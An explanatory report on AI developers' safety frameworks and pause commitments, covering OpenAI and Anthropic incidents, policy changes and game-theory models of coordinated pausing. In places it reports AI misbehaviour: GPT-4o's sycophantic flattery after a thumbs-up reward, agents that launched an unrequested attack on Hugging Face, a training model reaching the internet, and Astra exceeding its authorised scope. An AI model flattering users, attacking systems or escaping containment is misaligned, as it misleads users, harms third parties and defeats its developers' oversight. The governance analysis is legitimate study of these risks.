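| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments, summer 2026 | The same incidents | No | Higher-risk training stopped; other work continued | Several weeks, longer for some | New monitoring or manual review | Not disclosed |
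| OpenAI: Astra, from 7 August 2026 | Could not rule out Critical | Yes, but it did not specify these restrictions | Work below the new security standard stopped; other work continued | Some jobs still paused on 18 August | Move to more secure systems | Delayed research and release |
| OpenAI: largest RL run, August 2026 | The July attack and Astra's results | Partly | The largest run stopped; smaller runs continued | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements | Delayed research |
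| OpenAI: most capable models, September 2026 | A model in training reached the internet | For one run only | Training, evaluation and tool use stopped; security tests continued | 11 days | Repairs and attacks on its own systems | One training run abandoned |
| Meta: Muse model, reported September 2026 | Safety and security concerns | Not disclosed | Release stopped | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
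| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Possibly | Public release stopped; GPT-6.1 Sol went ahead | No end date given | None announced | A planned release |

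## When have warnings been overruled or rules relaxed?

When managers can decide for themselves whether to stop, they can also proceed despite a warning. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, although some of its testers had doubts. It withdrew the update within days and soon published a detailed account of what had gone wrong.

### The update that felt "slightly off"

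The update made GPT-4o *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. One was a new reward in RL training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

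The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It went ahead because users in the trial had liked the new version. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so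 even a few days of bad behaviour could affect many of them.

OpenAI admitted that the launch was "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison thought its biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' vibe checks (Willison (2025)). Those results were also weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, so good scores on its other tests showed little about whether the model was sycophantic. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to earn, so a model that had learned to flatter users would do well on it. The testers' impressions, though vague, had neither of these weaknesses.

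The testers also had no pause trigger to rely on. Some of OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but those mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for deception and false statements more to track progress than to stop a release. The company was also moving fast. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that, days before the rollback, an OpenAI employee boasted that "this is the quickest we've shipped an update to our main 4o line".

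OpenAI then changed its launch process. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

A promise to act on testers' impressions is hard to apply. If each of ten testers had a 10% chance of disliking a harmless update, at least one would object 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A company that cancelled a launch whenever a tester objected would therefore cancel most harmless updates. It could instead spend a few more days looking for the cause of the objection, which would have done OpenAI little harm in April 2025. OpenAI has not specified how strong an objection must be before it will act, so a manager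 can still dismiss one as too slight.

### A safety board that nobody asked

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review important releases. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval.

Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the newspaper published the story, Microsoft confirmed that small tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. It said the board had approved them later. The admission is good evidence because it went against Microsoft's interests.

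OpenAI's directors apparently heard about the test by chance. According to one journalist, Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which neither Altman nor Brockman had brought it up. Her account fits a complaint by Helen Toner, then a director, that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

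### The board that dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had full formal authority to do this. But more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days.

Three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Fortune (2024) describes them as focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most work. Kokotajlo told the magazine that this "sort of sealed the deal" for his view of how the company was changing, though he had no access to what happened behind the scenes.

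The crisis is an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a model for safety reasons, because the directors were not trying to do that. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis does show that a board's legal power may have little effect if the staff and the main investor refuse to accept its decision. It also threatened a planned share sale from which many employees stood to make money.

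An order to postpone one model by a month might be easier to enforce than the removal of the chief executive, because it would threaten fewer people's jobs and savings. The directors also lost support by telling the public little about their reasons. If a model had crossed a published threshold, they could have pointed to the rule and the test result.

### One week to test GPT-4o

The first version of GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, was an early trial of OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework. That July, the Washington Post reported that employees had complained that the company squeezed the new safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. The company had invited them to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team said the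 tests were sufficient but conceded that this had not been the best way to run them.

Several people agreed that the schedule was too tight, although most spoke anonymously. Nobody has shown that the tests missed a severe danger. Even so, if a launch date is fixed before testing starts, a bad result is harder to act on because everyone has already made plans around that date.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in the same month. The team studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024) reports that he said disagreements had reached a breaking point and called for cultural change. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research. Less than ten days later, it created the Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's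 safeguards, according to Fortune (2024).

Complaints about haste continued in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's safety testing had shrunk from months to days, Obsolete notes. Automation can make some tests faster without making them worse, so testing time is only a rough guide to quality. Time matters more for work that takes people weeks, such as finding new ways to draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

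### A footnote changed eight days before the launch

In the OpenAI cases, managers overrode or hurried the people doing the checking. Anthropic instead changed the standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, by narrowing the part of ASL-3 that protects a model's weights from theft.

The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee secretly working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a "minor revision" to a footnote.

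Critics disagreed, pointing out that "sophisticated insiders" now included employees with access to systems that process model weights, and that outsiders did not know how many employees could get such access. Employees with this access also have the best opportunity to steal the weights. The critics accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its standard at the last minute so that it could meet it.

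The change has a reasonable defence. Stopping theft by someone who needs access to the weights for their job is much harder than keeping out a criminal gang, and a company may sensibly leave the harder problem to a stricter standard. When Anthropic announced the new protections, it also noted that its policy let it apply ASL-3 without being sure that Opus 4 needed it.

But the timing matters because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which contains the amended footnote, still kept the company's original commitment to pause if the required protections were not ready. The amendment may have replaced a pause if Anthropic's security fell short of the old wording, but it made no difference to the launch if the security already met that wording. Anthropic has not published enough for outsiders to tell which was the case.

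The wording caused another dispute later, when critics said that staff at the data-centre companies hosting Anthropic's models might steal them. Someone at Anthropic replied that the May amendment had put this threat outside the policy's scope. The critics thought "insiders" could only mean Anthropic's own employees and perhaps its contractors. If the word also included data-centre staff, a change that Anthropic had called minor would mean the policy no longer covered theft by many people who had never worked for the company.

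Anthropic's amendment procedure, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, did not prevent the company from applying a weaker standard to a model it was about to release. A developer could avoid the suspicion that it weakened a standard to release a particular model if it applied weaker standards only to models it had not begun testing.

### What did OpenAI's framework require for GPT-5.3-Codex?

A company can also relax a rule by interpreting it narrowly. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in hacking ability. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework. The group argued that a High rating in that category also required safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place.

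OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. Its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked such autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and presented the safety report as a clarification, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

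OpenAI released the model with protections, which Fortune (2026) lists as safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced abilities and work to detect attackers. But most of these are meant to stop customers from misusing a model, while the dispute was about a model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that page 29 of the same document acknowledges that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

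OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to hacking and long-range autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in hacking ability but treated it as High as a precaution. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but concluded that the model lacked it based on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it would have added the disputed safeguards. The Midas Project doubted OpenAI's conclusion about autonomy because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

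OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense, since a model that loses track of a task after an hour is less likely to carry out a long plan against its developer. But OpenAI's critics have the better argument about procedure, because the company published the clarification with the model. It therefore resolved an unclear rule in its own favour when a stricter reading could have delayed the launch. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

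The disagreement could have had legal consequences. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and violations can lead to fines of millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Calvin and Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the models involved seemed to have met OpenAI's definition of Critical, which would have triggered its rule to halt development. Their case depends on which part of the definition one applies. One part is about finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, and breaking into one company does not prove that a model can do this. The other is about devising new kinds of attack from a broad goal. The agents came much closer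 to meeting that part, because they planned and carried out an attack nobody had asked for.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

A company can change the staff who apply its framework as well as the framework's wording. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, at the end of July. According to the newspaper, the company had assigned subjects such as biology and hacking to senior staff in other teams, as part of what it called a "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public.

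OpenAI denied that it had disbanded its preparedness team. It said the team still had research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Engadget corrected its earlier story and apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), adding that, as far as it knew, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. Constantin disagreed in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), noting that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed that responsibilities were divided by subject.

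The two accounts may describe the same arrangement. If three specialists work in different groups but report to one head of safety, OpenAI can call them a team, and a former member can reasonably feel that the team no longer exists. It matters more whether anyone still has the time and authority to consider all the risks together. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a combination of hacking ability and autonomy. If one person assessed hacking and another assessed autonomy, each might approve a model that was dangerous because it had both.

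CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Brockman argued OpenAI's technical progress called for "more robust" safeguards and that the changes would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". This is a serious argument, because specialists who work beside the people training a model can notice problems earlier and are less likely to overlook parts of the company they would otherwise never see. OpenAI also continued to make cautious assessments. Only days after the team's reported break-up, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

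But working closely with a product team also makes specialists less independent of it. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president as its previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left the company, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). One person told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that staff were not focused enough. That is a single anonymous opinion, given when several senior people outside safety had also left.

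### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, researchers who worked on monitoring its models. They had warned colleagues about possible new model designs that could make AI more capable but harder to understand or control. In particular, they feared losing the ability to monitor models' written reasoning.

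OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in chats with that person, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI dismissed the three a week later.

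OpenAI and the researchers it fired disagree about the reason. OpenAI said that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had disclosed. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces its statement in full. Korbak said his managers had told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and that he objected that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni denied leaking the company's intellectual property.

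Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the dispute. A company is entitled to protect its designs, and employees who work on safety are not thereby permitted to reveal them. Someone might use disappearing messages to hide a leak or simply for privacy. OpenAI might also have found a real breach but pursued it harder because it considered the researchers troublesome.

The dismissals could discourage dissent even if OpenAI's explanation was correct. Remaining staff know that three outspoken colleagues lost their jobs, but they cannot see the evidence against those colleagues. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* reports that the researchers said in a letter to the board and the company's safety committees that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture". An independent person could examine the evidence in confidence and tell staff whether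 it supported the company's explanation.

Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές* reports that the letter also asked OpenAI to suspend development of models that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI agreed that keeping advanced models open to monitoring required a commitment from the whole industry, including itself, but did not promise the suspension in its statement.

### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

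These cases vary widely in how much outsiders can establish.

| Case | Best evidence | What remains unknown or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | A named witness, then Microsoft's admission | Why nobody obtained approval first |
| OpenAI's board crisis, 2023 | Public events | How much safety concerns contributed |
| GPT-4o testing, 2024 | Several anonymous witnesses and a partial company admission | Whether the hurried tests missed anything serious |
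| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Company admission | How many testers objected, and how strongly |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 change, 2025 | Anthropic's published policy | Whether its security met the old wording |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Allegation, with the company conceding ambiguity | Whether the extra safeguards were mandatory |
| OpenAI's Preparedness team, 2026 | One newspaper's report, which OpenAI disputes | Whether anyone still assesses all the risks together |
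| Dismissed researchers, 2026 | Both sides confirm the dismissals; the motive is an allegation | What the investigation found |

Even if every allegation is true, this list can't establish how often developers ignore warnings, because the total number of warnings is unknown. A company publicly known to have overruled five serious warnings may have overruled half of them, if its staff raised ten, or 1%, if they raised 500 and it acted on the rest. The total is hard to learn because when managers listen to a tester and fix a model before launch, there is usually no incident to report and no former employee with a grievance to describe it.

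The list also omits warnings that a company wrongly overruled without suffering any visible harm. The public learned about GPT-4o's sycophancy because millions of people could see it, and about the test in India because a former employee spoke to a newspaper. A fault in a model used only by staff might never become public.

Most of the cases concern OpenAI, but this does not prove that it ignores more warnings than its rivals. It is unusually prominent, many of its former employees have spoken publicly, and some of the evidence comes from its own publications. A more secretive company could have overruled more warnings without as many becoming public. Developers could make comparison possible by publishing, for each launch, how many formal objections staff raised, how many changed the decision and how many were overruled by managers.

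## Can a promise to pause survive competition?

A company that pauses in response to its testers' warnings loses sales and perhaps its lead over rivals. If other developers carry on, an equally dangerous model may appear anyway. Whether a promise to pause can survive this pressure depends on exactly what the company promises, as a simple model with two firms shows.

### Two firms and two kinds of promise

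Suppose firms A and B each decide whether to pause or continue. The invented numbers below stand for how good each outcome is for a firm, counting both profit and safety.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both firms would rather pause together than race. But if A pauses whatever B does, B gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by pausing, so B continues and A gets nothing. If A credibly promises to pause only when B does, B can no longer get 4 by continuing alone. It gets 3 if it pauses and 1 if it races, so it pauses.

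The conditional promise works only if it binds A. B knows that once it has paused, A could get 4 by continuing. B has little reason to trust a voluntary policy that A's own board can amend.

Each firm must also be able to see what the other is doing. Suppose B pretends to pause, and A has a probability *q* of finding out in time and resuming its own work. B then gets 1 if A catches it and 4 otherwise, an average of 4 − 3*q*. B does better by cheating if this average is more than the 3 it would get by pausing, so *q* must be at least one-third to remove the incentive. If continuing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, A would need at least a 78% chance of catching B. Monitoring therefore has to be better when the gain from getting ahead is larger.

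If each firm promises to pause only after the other has paused, both can keep racing forever without breaking their promises. They need an agreed date, or an event that triggers both pauses at once.

The model leaves out what a firm loses from accidents it causes. Suppose a firm that continues expects to lose 1.5 from its own accidents. Continuing alone is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 from pausing together, and racing is worth −0.5, less than the 0 from pausing alone. The firm would therefore pause whatever its rival did, even without a promise. This holds for any expected loss above 1, but only if the firm bears that loss. Harm to strangers changes its decision only if the law, its customers or its conscience makes it take that harm into account.

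The model also assumes that both firms fear the same danger. A firm that thinks the danger is exaggerated might value a joint pause at only 0.5. It would then prefer to race, which is worth 1, and A's conditional promise would not change its decision. Some defenders of Anthropic's 2026 policy think certain rivals hold this view and would treat a leader's pause as a chance to catch up. Finally, there are more than two developers in reality, and they interact repeatedly. Repetition helps because a firm that cheats this year may find no partner next year, but having more firms makes agreement harder because each of them has to agree.

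### Why Anthropic withdrew its commitment

The main real case is Anthropic's. According to GovAI, the company used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risk at acceptable levels. This implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind, whether or not other developers paused. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. In it, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote of the industry standards that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

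Anthropic's main reason for giving up the commitment was a *collective action problem*, in which everyone would benefit if all acted but nobody benefits from acting alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others trained and sold models with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Giving up the commitment beforehand was more honest than doing so just before a launch, but it also means that nobody learned whether the commitment would have held.

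Unclear thresholds were another reason. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade governments and other companies to act. In biology, its models came to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. This uncertainty was enough for Anthropic to add safeguards to its own models, but it was a weak argument for asking everyone else to slow down.

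Anthropic had also expected governments to help with the hardest safeguards. Instead, it said, policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and federal discussion of safety in the United States had made little progress. Some of these safeguards may be more than any single firm can provide. RAND, an American research organisation, said its highest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

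These reasons support demanding regulation at least as well as they support a weaker policy. GovAI accepts that the collective action problem is real but thinks Anthropic is doing less to obtain stronger rules than its own argument implies it should.

### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic's duties depend on its competitors. The wording of the duties has not changed since February.

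| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it does |
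| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The two duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated research. A model that could help amateurs make biological weapons would trigger neither duty if it fell short of that threshold.

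Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is close to the conditional promise in the two-firm model. But it applies only if *all* the relevant competitors are careful, so one careless company releases Anthropic from it. The race people worry about most is a close one against a careless rival. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor uniformly careful competitors, so no duty to delay would apply.

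Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Since every duty to delay requires clear or strong evidence about competitors, it usually won't have to delay when it doesn't know. A company that wanted the opposite burden of proof could promise to delay unless it had evidence that a rival was racing ahead. The objection is that developers know little about one another's unreleased models, so this promise might impose a very expensive pause for no good reason.

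Anthropic's later reminder that it may also pause in other situations adds no further duty to delay.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on 1 April 2026, thezvi argued that Anthropic had broken a promise to pause, and that people had relied on that promise. His best evidence is how Anthropic's staff had described the old policy. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger quoted the passage in which Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind, and suggested that the critic had not read the policy.

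Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the company's models from state-backed hackers. Outsiders cannot check those conversations, but Hubinger's comments are public. He has since said he meant only that the policy stated clearly where its lines were, not that the lines would never move. His words allow that reading, but a reader at the time would hardly have taken it as the main point.

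An admission by Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, is more persuasive. He wrote that the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and included himself in the criticism.

The impression that the policy was firm matters because it was useful to Anthropic. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argued that the company and its staff had used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict laws. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but said its purpose had been to make regulation more likely by showing that such commitments could work in practice.

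The critics argue more broadly that a promise never constrained the company if the company drops it once keeping it becomes burdensome. Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and the estimated probability fell to about zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI developers, said that AI companies abandon their promises of expensive safety measures as soon as they have to pay for them. The only exception he could recall was Demis Hassabis turning down higher offers for DeepMind to accept Google's, which came with an ethics board, but he added that Google did not keep its promises about the board.

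This goes a little too far. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to build the filters and security controls it had ready for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. The policy seems to have constrained the company when compliance meant a manageable amount of extra work. There is no evidence that it could have made Anthropic give up its competitive position.

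The old promise was also never quite unconditional, because it contained an escape clause. GovAI gives the clause as one reason it worries less than some others about the change. GovAI had also doubted that Anthropic would really pause. Thezvi replies that the clause seemed meant for emergencies in which another developer had already passed a threshold or was about to. Under the new version, Anthropic can be the first to pass one.

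### The case against a rigid rule

GovAI describes three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the commitment and paused when its safeguards fell short, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and invoked the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the commitment and explained why. GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but came to prefer this third option, combined with the regular risk reports and published list of safety goals that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

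Defenders of the rewrite believe a pause by Anthropic alone would have achieved little. It might have had to last for years, because protecting against state-backed hackers requires extreme measures. Rivals would have used the pause to attract staff and investors, and politicians who did not share the company's fears would have thought it alarmist. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company felt that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

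Their other argument concerns honesty. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have triggered enormously expensive safeguards or a pause, so the people assessing the model had a strong reason to conclude that it had not crossed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had seen the old policy at work from inside the company, thinks it is easier to describe a risk candidly when the description does not commit the company to stopping.

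The argument about honesty identifies a real problem, since a developer that must pause when its model crosses a threshold has a reason to conclude that it hasn't. But removing the pause is an odd solution. An outside body could have made that decision, just as police rather than drivers measure speed, which would have dealt with the temptation and kept the threshold. Anthropic said in February that the established organisations and procedures for such reviews did not exist, and GovAI replied that the company could do more to help create them.

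It is harder to judge whether a pause would have been useless, because nobody has tried one on that scale. GovAI thinks a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act. A risk report that calls the danger unacceptable but justifies a launch anyway would be much easier to ignore. Chris Painter of METR worried that without thresholds that could stop development, danger might rise gradually, with no single moment when anyone raised the alarm.

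Anthropic also had options between an open-ended pause and no commitment at all. GovAI suggests that it could have promised a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain level of ability. These promises would have placed little burden on Anthropic, and competitors could not have exploited them as they could a long pause.

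Habryka accepts much of the defence but still blames the company. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also that Anthropic should never have published it and should be held accountable for breaking its word. That accountability includes a loss of trust, which matters in the two-firm model because a conditional promise can persuade a rival to pause only if the rival believes it. Rivals have now seen Anthropic withdraw a commitment that its own staff had called clear.

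### Clauses that let a company follow its rivals down

METR's original 2023 proposal for these policies already suggested an escape clause, under which a developer could continue past its limits if less careful companies were rushing ahead. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. Later clauses differ on what a rival must do before a company may relax its own requirements.

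| Policy | What a competitor must do | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Scale so recklessly that global catastrophe is likely and imminent | Loosen its restrictions | An extreme emergency, in which AI would help with defence |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so pose a serious risk to the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious case to the US government for regulation |
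| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | Confirm that the risks have changed, say so publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk and keep safeguards more protective |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing | Continue without meeting the industry standard | Publish its reasoning, and keep its existing protections |

OpenAI announced its clause in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that this came shortly after reports that the company had cut back its safety reviews, and Fortune (2025) reported that the clause had drawn criticism. The clause is nevertheless stricter than Anthropic's from the previous October. OpenAI can use its clause only after a rival releases a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic could have used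 its own if it believed a rival was about to build one, which is easy to believe about a secretive competitor.

OpenAI's clause is weak because the company itself decides whether it has met the conditions. The clause also lets the least careful developer affect everyone's standards. Suppose two companies block 99% of dangerous requests and a third releases an equally capable model that blocks 80%. Each careful company could then argue that dropping to 90% would still leave it more protective than the third and would barely change the overall risk, because anyone it turned away could use the third company's model.

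By 2026 Anthropic had changed its default safeguards for future models. As GovAI explains, the company used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and promises to raise them if competitors do better or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches could result in the same safeguards if everyone had perfect information. But when nobody is sure what rivals are doing, the weaker safeguards now stay in place, whereas previously the stronger ones would have.

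These clauses rest on the idea of marginal risk, some uses of which are much sounder than others. Suppose that five companies sell models that would be equally useful to a terrorist, and that the chance of an attack is 10% as long as any of the five is available. If one company withdraws its model, the chance is still 10%. Each company can truthfully claim that its own marginal risk is zero, although the five together are responsible for the whole 10%. If they all keep selling for that reason, the danger remains, so a joint agreement or a law is needed.

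Accidents are different because one company's pause lowers the total risk even if its rivals continue. Suppose each of the five has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster when a model escapes during training. The chance of at least one disaster is 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵). If one company stops, it falls to 7.8%, so the pause removes nearly all of that company's 2%. A rival's recklessness may therefore excuse selling a model that customers could get elsewhere, but it does little to excuse poor containment. The attack on Hugging Face was a failure of containment, and OpenAI could not have used a competitor's product to argue that the attack would have happened anyway.

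If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, its policy requires more explanation than usual. It must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision and describe the benefits of continuing. It must also report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. This last requirement is well chosen, because a company that says competition forces it to continue should be able to show that it has tried to remove that pressure.

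### A plan for pausing together

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way for developers to stop at the same time. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside specialists test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
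3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop the same kinds of work.
4. The developer secures the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with outside help.
5. Work resumes only when the developers reach a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Under this scheme, a failed test stops all developers at once, so none of them has to pause first. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who makes sure that developers have stopped.

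| Version | Who checks | Who allows a restart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer | Nobody can enforce it |
| A contract between developers | The developers | The developers together | May break competition law, and a developer could pay the penalty and continue |
| A shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Developers may not trust one body with so much power |
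| A legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Slow to introduce, and open to lobbying |

They considered the shared auditor the most promising compromise between usefulness and feasibility, and thought the law should eventually require pauses. In terms of the two-firm model, an auditor with access to every company would let each know what the others were doing, and a contract or law would make the promises binding.

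Competition law is the most awkward obstacle to a joint pause. The European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and the US Sherman Act bans unreasonable restraints of trade. American courts may reject a public benefit such as safety as a defence. An agreement by the largest developers to release nothing for three months would look much like a cartel limiting its output.

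Alaga and Schuett suggest several ways to reduce the danger. Companies could make separate commitments without discussing them, or have an auditor tell competitors about a failed test so that the companies never speak directly. They could also consult the authorities in advance or seek an exemption like those other industries have obtained. Anthropic's appendix is a separate commitment that responds to what competitors do without requiring their agreement, but it doesn't bind them.

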